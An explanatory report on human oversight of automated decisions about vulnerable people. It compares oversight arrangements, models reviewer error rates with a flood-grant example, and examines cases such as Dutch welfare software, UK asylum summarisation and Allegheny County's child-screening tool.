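# Human oversight of automated decisions about vulnerable people

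## What the oversight arrangements are, and what accountability means

Governments, aid agencies and companies use computer systems to decide, or help decide, who gets welfare benefits, emergency aid, protection from harm or support in a crisis. Human oversight covers the ways people check and correct these systems and control their rules. An official may approve each decision before it takes effect. Staff may monitor a system that decides on its own, or review a case when the person concerned complains. The public, or the people who depend on the help, may also have a say in the rules. These arrangements serve different purposes, but writers use the same few phrases, especially "human in the loop", for several of them.

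An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or largely determines through a score, a flag or a recommendation. The definition is wide because there is no sharp line between advising and deciding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes four steps: prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. These steps are easy enough to separate on an organisation chart. A model predicts that a family does not qualify, the software turns the prediction into the word "refuse", an official decides, and a payments office acts. In practice, however, the official can end up with little part in the decision.

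*Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) describes a crisis-counselling system near the advising end of the range. Software classifies callers' messages and displays the results in real time to a human counsellor, who does the counselling. A hypothetical official near the other end has 10,000 files to review at three minutes each, a total of 500 hours, and clicks to confirm when the screen shows "refuse". The official has formally made the decision, but the system has determined the outcome. Whether a system advises or decides matters legally because some protections cover only decisions that a machine makes alone.

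### A flood and 10,000 applications

To compare the arrangements, suppose 10,000 households apply for an emergency grant after a flood. A system recommends 6,000 grants, of which 300 are wrong, and 4,000 refusals, of which 800 are wrong.

| | Entitled | Not entitled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System recommends a grant | 5,700 | 300 | 6,000 |
| System recommends refusal | 800 | 3,200 | 4,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 3,500 | 10,000 |

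The system is right in 8,900 cases, or 89%. One in five of its recommended refusals is wrong, compared with one in twenty of its recommended grants, and about 12% of the households entitled to help would get none. Nobody at the agency can see this table. Staff see only 6,000 recommended grants and 4,000 recommended refusals, and have to find the errors some other way.

A wrongful grant, which gives help to someone not entitled to it, costs the relief fund money and can also hurt the household if the agency later demands repayment. A wrongful refusal denies help to someone entitled to it, and the harm depends on that person's circumstances. A refusal is a nuisance to a family with savings, insurance and a cousin who is a lawyer, but it may be a disaster for a family that is sleeping in a school hall and lost its papers and phone in the water.

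Here, a vulnerable person is someone who depends on a decision, has little margin to absorb an error and has little means to contest it. The same person can be vulnerable to one decision and not to another. A pensioner with a good income may be in no danger from a refused flood grant but in great danger from a missed call to a crisis line. When people cannot challenge a refusal, the agency is also less likely to learn that the refusal was wrong.

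### Four arrangements

Three questions separate the arrangements better than their names do: when the person acts, on what, and with what power.

| Arrangement | When the person acts | On what | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Before the decision takes effect | One case | To approve, change or reject it |
| Human on the loop | While the system is deciding | A stream of cases | To intervene or stop the system |
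| Review on request | After the decision, if the affected person asks | One case | To reconsider and replace the decision |
| Society in the loop | Before the system runs, and at intervals afterwards | The rules | To help set goals and trade-offs, and to check that the system keeps to them |

With a human in the loop, an official must approve each flood grant or refusal before it goes out, so the agency needs 10,000 approvals. A decision by the official that departs from the recommendation is called an override. With a human on the loop, payments and refusal letters go out immediately. A supervisor might notice that one district is getting refusals at twice the rate of its neighbour and halt the run, but would probably never open a particular household's file.

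Review on request reaches only the households that ask for it. Reviewers will rarely see the 300 wrongful grants, since a household that received a grant has no reason to complain. How many of the 800 wrongful refusals they correct depends first on how many of those families know they can ask for a review and manage to do so.

Society in the loop concerns questions that no one can answer from a single file, such as whether a dry flat without electricity counts as flooded, or how many wrongful refusals the agency should accept to prevent one wrongful grant. Rahwan sums it up as a human in the loop plus a social contract. Its humanitarian version, community in the loop, gives people affected by a crisis a share in designing, deploying and overseeing a system. An agency can combine any of these arrangements, and readers can infer little from a description of one about whether the others exist.

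### Where the loop came from

The vocabulary comes from engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, with particular attention to people supervising machines that could do part of the work themselves. Six years later, the workshop report *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gave this supervisory control a strict definition. One or more operators set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it. The computer itself closes the control loop by sensing its surroundings, acting on them and sensing the result. The name comes from an analogy with an office, where a manager gives general directions, staff turn them into detailed actions, and the manager receives summaries.

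Sheridan and Hennessy split the supervisor's work into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. Monitoring and small adjustments follow each other closely, while lessons feed back into plans only after long delays. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to override the automatic closing. They also recognised that the supervisor of a complex, partly autonomous system cannot be aware of everything happening in it.

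Later writers have used both "in the loop" and "on the loop" for Sheridan's supervisory control. Rahwan cites Sheridan's definition when explaining the human in the loop, whereas the United States Air Force (2009), in a long-range plan for unmanned aircraft, described supervisory control as "man on the loop". The Air Force's label fits better, because Sheridan's machine runs between instructions without waiting for approval.

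Military usage then drew the line between the labels more sharply. The Air Force plan predicted that people would increasingly monitor the execution of certain decisions instead of making them, while keeping the ability to override the system instantly. The plan expected technology to cut the cycle from observation to action to microseconds or less by 2047. A person cannot veto a single step in a cycle that short, so the override has to apply to something larger than one step. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, Colonel Brandon Baker, the Air Force's director of remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, describes a change from a pilot in control of one aircraft to a pilot in charge of a fleet, with a human still deciding on air strikes.

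The campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch spread the terms beyond the armed forces with its report *Losing Humanity* (2012), which classifies robotic weapons by how much humans are involved in their use. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does so under an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon does so with no human input. Human Rights Watch (2013) later explained in a briefing paper that the report's term "fully autonomous weapons" also covers weapons that technically have a human on the loop but are supervised so little that they in effect operate without one. The same could happen to the flood agency's system if its supervisor sees only a daily total of payments and so has no way of knowing when to stop it.

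Other labels make these distinctions less clear. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) draws on 2019 European Union guidelines to add "human in command", meaning ultimate human authority over a system, including its objectives. Yet its example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a system's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial, which is hard to distinguish from a human in the loop. "Human over the loop" is also used, usually for some kind of supervision. In either case, it is sensible to set the label aside and find out when the person acts, on what, and with what power.

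### The humanwashing objection

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would go further and stop using the word "loop" in most discussions of decision systems. They use "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing", for language that makes a system look as good as possible by mentioning a human without disclosing what the human does.

Part of their case is technical. In a robot's control loop, information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the moving parts, and a person can be part of that loop. A decision about someone's benefits has no such loop, because information arrives from many sources, a decision goes out, and nobody routinely expects the outcome to flow back to those sources. The flood grants fit this description fairly well. The agency loses sight of a household it wrongly refuses, so 800 such errors may produce no signal.

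The phrase "in the loop" is ambiguous. Someone whose colleagues keep them in the loop receives information and normally need not act on it, whereas a person in a control loop is there to act. An agency can therefore truthfully say that a human is in the loop, meaning that an official gets a copy of the decision, and let the public assume that the official makes it.

Wilson and colleagues present an argument, not a field study, and propose surveys and observation of reviewers at work as the next step. They slightly overstate the absence of a return path, since complaints and appeals do bring back information, though only from the people who make them. But they seem right on the main point, that saying "a human is in the loop" does not yet describe the oversight. They want researchers to establish who takes part, what those people can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has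 any effect. Asking what the reviewer can see is a useful addition to the three questions above, because an official may have full power over a case but see only the recommendation on the screen.

### Correcting errors and having someone to answer for them

Rahwan gives two functions for a person overseeing an automated system. The person can spot misbehaviour by the system and correct it. In his example, a credit-scoring system rejects an adult because someone mistyped the applicant's age, and a human notices the mistake from the photograph. The person can also be accountable for the system, bearing the consequences of a mistake and so having a reason to prevent it. The accountable person may be close to the action, like a drone's operator, or far from it, like the programmers who spend years developing a self-driving car.

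An oversight arrangement can correct errors without making anyone answer for them, or do the reverse. If a senior official signs all 4,000 flood refusals in an afternoon, every letter has a name on it, but the 800 errors remain. If a data team instead compares the refusals with satellite pictures overnight and quietly reverses 500 of them, most of the errors are corrected, but nobody has to explain the 300 that remain or how the system came to make them.

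The correcting function is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what it does not flag, despite contrary evidence. An official with this bias might confirm the refusal of a family whose file contains a photograph of its flooded kitchen, or pass a wrongful grant because no warning appeared. Sheridan and Hennessy described something similar in 1984. They cited a 1982 finding that relatively inexperienced operators may hand a task to a computer even when readily available evidence shows that they do it better and faster themselves, although Sheridan and Hennessy wrote that one would expect novices to distrust an unfamiliar system. They also observed that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, which may differ from its actual trustworthiness.

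### What accountability requires

Rahwan's accountable entity needs a fuller definition, because "accountability" can mean almost anything good about an institution. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), criticises this loose usage and defines accountability narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Consequences need not follow in every case, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

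Bovens counts parliaments, courts, audit offices, ombudsmen, professional tribunals and the press among accountability forums. He is less sure about client panels and interest groups, which often lack the power to judge or to sanction. This matters for flood victims, whose most natural forum would be a client panel.

The narrow definition excludes several things that agencies like to count as accountability. If the flood agency publishes its error rates, that is transparency, which helps a forum but does not create one. A village meeting that helps choose the grant criteria is participation, because it contributes to policy beforehand. Accountability in Bovens's sense looks back at conduct, so the meeting becomes a forum only if the agency must return and answer to it. The power to override a system is control, and a reviewer can have plenty of it without having to justify how they used it.

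For Bovens, the actor is a person or an organisation. Software is neither, so someone else has to answer for what it does, and it can be hard to establish who. A supplier built the flood system, a manager chose the cut-off score, an official confirmed the refusals and a minister announced the scheme. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and sets out four ways for a forum to deal with it. The forum can hold the whole organisation to account; hold the person at the top to account; pick any member to answer for the collective, which he thinks is rarely fair; or judge each individual by their own contribution, which he considers morally the most adequate. Holding the organisation to account is more practical in that the forum doesn't first have to establish which official did what.

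In everyday talk about accountability, people also conflate answerability, liability and redress. Answerability is the duty to explain oneself and take questions. Liability is exposure to legal consequences such as fines, damages or criminal penalties. Bovens has a broader range of consequences in mind, including a ruined career. Redress is correction of the wrong decision and repair of the harm it caused. The three can occur separately. For example, Bovens notes that many ombudsmen are very effective at securing redress even though they cannot impose formal sanctions.

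In the flood case, the agency's director might explain the 800 wrongful refusals to parliament and then resign, but the 800 households would still have no grant. Alternatively, the agency might pay all 800 a year later without explaining what went wrong. The households would then have their money, but the family in the school hall needed it in the week of the flood.

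## Human in the loop: reviewing each case before the decision

An official who must approve every flood refusal can stop a wrongful one only by noticing something that the system missed, misread or never received. That depends on what appears first on the screen, what else is in the file, how many files are waiting, and what happens to an official who disagrees with the system.

### One case, from application to decision

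Caseworkers in one Dutch city use a tool called Avola to assess welfare claims. Avola is a business rule engine, software that applies written rules, in this case the laws on who qualifies for benefits. Legal experts check the coded version of those laws, and a caseworker makes the final decision on each claim. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied the tool in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, using the city's public algorithm register, internal documents, interviews and workshops.

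Suppose a woman applies for benefits a month after losing her job, and an official database still lists her old wages. Avola takes the wages from the database, applies the income rule correctly and recommends refusal. If the caseworker sees the recommendation before the documents, they read the rest of the file with an answer already in mind, which makes it easier to skim past a letter from the woman's former employer.

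Looking up the wages again in the same database would only reproduce the error. The caseworker needs evidence that the system did not use, such as the dismissal letter, a bank statement or a phone call to the woman. A call might take ten minutes, which is a lot if the day's target allows fifteen minutes per file. The caseworker then confirms the refusal or overrides it, and records any override with whatever reasons the agency requires.

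De Troya and colleagues work through a similar hypothetical, after a researcher at the municipal ombudsman's office raised the problem of out-of-date records. They use system-theoretic process analysis, a method from safety engineering that looks for ways a control can fail to prevent a loss. One is failing to act when action is needed, as when a caseworker lets the wrong refusal through. Another is acting when no action is needed, as when a caseworker overrides a correct recommendation. In the woman's case, Avola applied the law correctly but used the wrong income. De Troya and colleagues suggest that caseworkers may trust Avola too much because they think it merely implements the law and so avoids the biases of systems trained on data.

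### The price of disagreeing

Quality-assurance staff check whether caseworkers were justified in departing from Avola's recommendations. De Troya and colleagues suggest that caseworkers may be short of time and reluctant to disagree if they then have to write a report for those staff to inspect. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not establish it. The eight participants came from the municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil society organisations, and none was a caseworker.

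There is firmer evidence about the design of IPIC ("Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases"). Officials at the Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for immigration, use this tool to pick out migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes the tool using details that the campaigning organisation obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection. The training materials mention deportations and the conditions on people released on immigration bail, where a careless acceptance could do a great deal of harm.

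In a case before the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, the Home Office described IPIC more modestly, as a tool whose rules include or exclude certain conditions to recommend which immigration action staff might consider next. The stated aim is to give staff more time for casework by sparing them the search for the next record. A recommendation to consider a case is less than a decision on it, but Privacy International has a point that officials with targets and a backlog may accept the tool's recommendations because rejecting them takes more work.

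Suppose, for example, that the flood agency allows three minutes per file and requires a note for every override. If the note takes six minutes to write, each override uses the time allowed for two other files. An official who is certain that a refusal is wrong will probably write the note anyway, but one who is 60% sure may let the refusal stand, even though a 60% chance of error is an excellent reason to look further.

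Asking for reasons only from officials who disagree with the system also skews what the agency learns. Quality staff who read override notes can find officials who overrode correct outputs, but not those who approved wrong ones, because officials who agree don't write notes. Officials therefore risk criticism for only one of the two mistakes they can make, and they can avoid that criticism by always agreeing.

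The rule is defensible because officials have prejudices and bad days, and an override can deny help to someone the system would have paid. If the note discourages weak hunches more than well-founded objections, decisions will improve. But the agency could get most of that benefit by asking for a short reason whether the official agrees or overrides, ideally citing the document that settled the matter. "Dismissal letter, 3 March" takes seconds to write and is harder to make up than "agreed". The agency could also audit a random sample of agreements alongside the overrides.

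### When review reduces errors

The two mistakes can be put into a formula. Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and f the share of correct outputs that reviewers spoil. For every 100 cases, reviewers remove 100·c·e errors and add 100·f·(1 − e) new ones. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

c·e > f·(1 − e)

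Any system worth using is right much more often than it is wrong, so reviewers have many more chances to spoil an output than to correct one. The flood system has an error rate of 11%, so e = 0.11. Dividing both sides by f·e shows that c/f must be greater than 0.89/0.11, or about 8. Reviewers must therefore be more than about eight times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one to correct more outputs than they spoil.

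Reviewers who seem competent can still increase the number of errors. Suppose they correct half of the errors they see and spoil one correct output in ten (c = 0.5 and f = 0.1). If they review all 10,000 cases, they correct 550 of the 1,100 errors but spoil 890 of the 8,900 correct outputs, so the total number of errors rises to 1,440.

The result is better if they review only the 4,000 refusals, of which 20% are wrong. They correct 400 of the 800 wrongful refusals and wrongly overturn 320 of the 3,200 correct ones, so the errors in this group fall from 800 to 720. For these reviewers, the break-even error rate is f/(c + f), or about 17%. The refusals are above it at 20%, while the recommended grants are far below it at 5%.

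| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 800 | 300 | 1,100 |
| Review of all 10,000 cases | 970 | 470 | 1,440 |
| Review of the 4,000 refusals | 400 | 620 | 1,020 |

Perhaps the most surprising number in the table is the 970 wrongful refusals under full review. An agency might well introduce full review to prevent such refusals, yet here it adds 170. The reviewers approve 400 eligible families whom the system would have refused, but they refuse 570 whom it would have paid.

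In practice the agency won't know e, c or f. The city's own fundamental rights assessment of Avola included a question about error metrics. According to de Troya and colleagues, the answer was that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. If errors are that rare, case review is harder to justify as a way to reduce them, because with an error rate of 1% the reviewers would have to be 99 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. But the city lacks the figures to notice if errors are more common. De Troya and colleagues add that the city may handle complaints one at a time without looking for patterns, so errors that repeat across many claims could go undetected.

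An agency can estimate all three figures by having experienced staff decide a random sample of files without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's decision. The figures will change, though. Reviewers who become more suspicious will probably correct more errors and wrongly change more correct outputs. Both rates also vary between files. For example, an error is much easier to catch when a dismissal letter is clipped to the front of the file.

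### Why a wrongful refusal should usually count for more

Reviewing the refusals takes 200 hours and replaces 400 wrongful refusals with 320 wrongful grants. That is 80 fewer errors overall, which seems a small benefit for that much work if we assume that both kinds of error are equally bad.

Suppose the agency decides that a wrongful refusal is w times as bad as a wrongful grant. Reviewing refusals is then worthwhile if w·c·e > f·(1 − e), or w > 0.8 in this example. If more generous reviewers overturn 20% of the correct refusals, they add 640 wrongful grants while correcting 400 wrongful refusals, and the errors in this group rise from 800 to 1,040. Review is then worthwhile only if w is above 1.6, so an agency that thinks a wrongful refusal is at least twice as bad should still prefer review to no review.

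The case for a high w is that an agency can reclaim a wrongful grant later but cannot undo the week a family spent in a school hall. This argument is weaker when the relief fund is fixed, because each wrongful grant may use up money meant for an entitled household further down the queue. In that case, 320 wrongful grants might leave almost as many families unpaid, and w would be close to 1.

In this example, reviewing all 10,000 cases increases both kinds of error, so no value of w can justify it. When the value does matter, officials will apply one even if the agency hasn't set it. If each official privately decides how much doubt justifies a refusal, families in the same circumstances will get different decisions.

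### What experiments have found about reviewers

Early experiments gave little reason to expect a reviewer to be eight times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to make predictions about defendants awaiting trial and about loan applicants with the help of a risk score. The researchers varied how the score was presented. Some versions improved performance, but participants could not judge their own accuracy or the score's in any version, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed better. They also used the score in biased ways. The participants had no professional training in the task, so the results may not generalize well to experienced caseworkers.

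Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, came closer to testing real officials. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group of whom were civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it. Participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. In the second experiment, people were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whichever source it came from.

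The civil servants did not show this second pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more vigilant. If so, it is encouraging that vigilance can change, but an agency can hardly rely on a recent national scandal to maintain it.

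A larger study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested more directly whether reviewers can restrain a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased system. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the system was biased. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but not nationality bias. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

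These participants went against the advice in almost half of the cases, so they were not rubber-stamping it. But they went against fair and biased advice equally often. An agency that cites a high override rate as proof of active oversight could have reviewers who do the same.

In the formula, reviewers who override wrong and right outputs at the same rate have c = f, and they reduce errors only if the system is wrong more than half the time. Officials who overrode 45% of the flood outputs at random would increase errors from 1,100 to 4,610. Gaudeul and colleagues' result shows that an entire system can be biased without its reviewers trusting it any less. It does not mean that professionals override at random, because the study did not measure c or f, and a biased system can still give sound advice on many applicants.

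The experiments suggest that the ability to tell good advice from bad is less common than the willingness to disagree. But participants in an experiment don't face the pressure of a family waiting for an answer or a manager counting files, so these findings need to be checked against field results, which come next in the report.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

The most direct way to stop a recommendation from influencing the reviewer is to hide it until they have made a provisional decision. Green and Chen tested a version of this in which participants made their own prediction, then saw the score and could revise. It did not fix the failures they found in the other versions. An official who judges first may still judge badly, and may abandon a good judgement on seeing a different recommendation.

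However, judging first also lets the agency see where the official and the system disagree. With c = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the officials would disagree with 720 of the 4,000 flood refusals, of which 400 were errors and 320 were correct. Suppose a second official spends fifteen minutes on each of the 720, for a total of 180 hours, and gets four out of five right. The second official would confirm 320 of the corrections and let through only 64 of the mistaken overrides. Errors across the 4,000 cases would then fall to 544, compared with 720 after a single review. But 480 wrongful refusals would remain instead of 400, so an agency that considers a wrongful refusal more than 3.2 times as bad as a wrongful grant should keep the first official's overrides.

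Explanations have helped less than hoped. In an article for The Parliament Magazine, researchers reported that people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after being told how it worked and using it for several rounds. A reviewer can't identify which cases a system got wrong just from knowing how it works in general. Explanations that state the fact behind a recommendation seem more promising. If the explanation is "Refused because the April wage record is above the limit", the woman's caseworker can compare that record with the dismissal letter. Citing the relevant article of the benefits law might only strengthen the impression that the tool has implemented the law and must be right.

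Training with planted errors would let officials practise on files whose correct outcome the agency already knows. A trainer might add 100 wrong refusals and 100 correct ones to the queue, then tell the officials which errors they missed and which correct refusals they overturned. The files must be copies or closed cases, so that the exercise harms no applicant. It is an open question whether such training has a lasting effect on c, and officials may learn to spot the trainer's rather obvious errors instead of the system's.

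The exercise would at least measure c and f, although 100 files of each kind give only rough estimates. If officials spoil 10 of the 100 correct outputs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 16%. For the flood refusals, review at c = 0.5 reduces errors only if f is below 12.5%, which falls within that range, so the exercise could not settle whether the review was worth having. The agency would do better to include more correct files than wrong ones, because among these refusals a one-point rise in f adds as many errors as a four-point fall in c.

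One remedy is to give reviewers more time per case, which an agency could do by having them review only the refusals. At three minutes each, all 10,000 flood files would take 500 hours to review. The same hours would allow seven and a half minutes for each of the 4,000 refusals. That is enough to open the documents and perhaps look at a photograph of the kitchen, but not to phone everyone. The agency also has to protect this time, because a manager facing a backlog will see it as spare capacity.

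Some of the difficulty comes from the work of checking each case. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four small groups of computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's particular weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades.

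Faas and colleagues use four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct, which someone exhausted or drunk lacks, and the motivation to do the job properly. The IPIC official has the power to reject a recommendation, but targets and compulsory explanations weaken the motivation to do so. The woman's caseworker may have both power and motivation but still fail for lack of knowledge if nobody has uploaded the dismissal letter.

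Faas and colleagues drew on research on job design and the workshops to develop twelve considerations for oversight software, whose aims include keeping the work meaningful, keeping its demands tolerable and making it easy to contact colleagues. Their participants asked for a clear account of their responsibilities and for contact with others doing the same job. These proposals are sensible, but the workshops were meant to generate ideas and did not test whether reviewers catch a larger share of errors when their work is better designed.

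### When a language model writes the summary

All of these remedies depend on the reviewer being able to compare the system's output with the evidence. That is harder when a language model summarises the evidence, even if the model recommends nothing. An asylum caseworker who relies on a summary of an interview may weigh every fact in it carefully without learning about a fact that was left out.

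The UK Home Office has moved quickly from trying such summaries to using them widely. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the official who decides the claim. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared officials who had the tool with officials who did not, in two eight-week pilots in 2024. Those with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Quality checks on a sample of decisions found similar results in both groups.

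That last finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because technical specialists read every summary before the officials did and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore did not test how officials respond to a bad summary. The officials interviewed did not feel that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people cannot easily notice the influence of something they never saw. In the evaluation's survey, about six of the 26 users who replied (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries.

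The Home Office largely dropped the specialists' check when it moved the tool to full use. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, reports that all asylum caseworkers have had the tool since April and that Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. The error rate in the Home Office's sample checks was higher than in the pilot. Open Rights Group campaigns against the use of AI in immigration decisions, but these findings come from ministers' answers and letters and from freedom of information responses.

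Even the pilot's 9% error rate would mean 900 flawed summaries in every 10,000. Checking 0.3% of the 10,000 would cover 30 summaries and, on average, catch about three of the flawed ones. Many of the others will be harmless, because the missing fact did not matter or the caseworker found it in the transcript. The tool uses GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a newer one might well make fewer mistakes, but the Home Office would struggle to confirm this with so few checks.

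In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026) pointed out that the tool follows the "human in the loop" principle and that officials cannot use it to decide a claim. An official does make the decision, but this does not settle who selects the evidence. A legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, as reported by the immigration law site EIN, stresses that the tool creates new text for the official to consider rather than simply indexing or organising the original.

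Officials can catch a claim that a summary invents more easily than a fact it omits. They can check an invented claim by searching the transcript for it. But if the summary omits that an applicant was tortured, nothing in it prompts a search, and only a full reading of the transcript would reveal the gap. That reading would use up the 23 minutes that the tool had saved.

Linking each statement to a page of the transcript would help with distortions and inventions, but only a little with omissions. The designers left these references out of the pilot to keep the tool simple, and some officials told the Home Office evaluators that they saved little time as a result. The Home Office's companion tool, which searches and summarises information about applicants' countries of origin, points users to its sources and requires them to open the full document. It still saved an average of 37 minutes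 per case in its pilot, so a tool can save time even when officials have to open the original documents.

Child protection is harder, because the important fact may not be in any one sentence of the case notes. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that worried it was staying involved with some families for too long. They used language models to find case notes relevant to each family's agreed goals, such as a parent learning to control their anger. The models could help signal progress or departures from the plan, but they failed to detect cases whose direction only became clear through a social worker's trained judgement. Practitioners most wanted support with those cases. A supervisor who relied on such a tool to choose what to read would get the most help with families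 whose notes were already easy to interpret.

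## How case review has worked in child protection, policing, welfare and aid

In the experiments, people disagreed with a system quite readily but were poor at choosing when to do so. Some child protection staff in the United States have chosen better. They often see a risk score when deciding which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. Failing to investigate may leave a child in danger, but an unnecessary investigation is intrusive and can draw a family further into the child welfare system.

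### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version as a pair of models. One estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated the report. The other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Each produced a score from 1 to 20.

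The caseworker who takes the call gathers information, recommends whether to investigate, and then runs the tool. A supervisor sees the recommendation and the score and makes the final decision. Both see one number, the highest score from either model for any child in the report. A foster-care score of 18 or more triggers a "mandatory" investigation notice, but a supervisor can override it by documenting a reason. The score matters only where staff have a choice, mostly in reports of neglect, truancy or parental drug use, because state law requires them to investigate alleged physical or sexual abuse.

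The county has described the prediction in different ways. A document by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) refers to safety problems so serious that a judge will order a child's removal within two years. The department's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, refers to the likelihood of harm. These differ because a judge can only remove a child whose case reaches the court, so a model could predict removals well and still miss children whose abuse nobody reports.

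In the tool's first year and a half, a fault gave staff wrong scores for some families. Live database queries returned zeros for facts that were in the records, so the calculation could omit part of a family's history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with recalculated ones, using 11,802 reports from August 2016 to December 2017. Most errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove a mandatory notice.

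Staff were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. Even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low, staff were as likely to investigate a family that should have had a mandatory notice as one that did.

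They were less good at rejecting false alarms. They dismissed, without investigation, 43% of reports with a mandatory notice that should not have been issued, compared with 34% of all reports with a mandatory notice. That difference is in the right direction but far smaller than the eightfold ratio that reviewers needed in the flood example. The comparison is loose because a family with a false notice may still need a visit because of what the caller said, and a family with a correct notice may not need one.

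The recalculated scores are also an imperfect benchmark. Some differed from the displayed scores because the records had changed since the call, for example when staff named a different adult as the suspected abuser. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought these changes mattered less than the fault. But if investigations prompted some of the updates, the study would slightly overstate how well staff had spotted scores that were too low.

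### Why these staff could see the errors

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test what made the difference, but they offer a plausible explanation. Staff had information from the call, which the tool did not use, and they could open the county's records, which showed the history that the faulty queries had missed. They had also learned to read those records before the tool was introduced.

This last advantage may fade as staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior staff who had made decisions before the tool was in use. Following a good score more closely may well be an improvement, but if a future fault omits a family's history, there may be fewer staff who can tell that it is missing.

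The county still uses the tool in 2026, but the fault that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied was in the first version. The county replaced that version in December 2018 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019). According to Cheng and colleagues, the second version stopped using public assistance records and added birth records.

### The racial gap in investigations

Cheng and colleagues calculated that if Allegheny County had investigated every report with a score of 15 or more, it would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff using the tool actually investigated 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 points. In observations and interviews, 13 caseworkers and supervisors described weighing the whole report and adjusting for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

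The county then sent the researchers corrected data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, found gaps of 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 points for staff using it, so the main result held. In the first analysis the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than staff using it, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate, so the researchers withdrew any firm conclusion about which was more accurate.

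A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because the need for investigation may differ between groups. The comparison is also with a policy the county says it would never adopt. A family might care more about whether staff treat people more equally with the tool than without it. In the corrected data, the gap barely changed, from 7.8 points before the tool to 7.1 points after.

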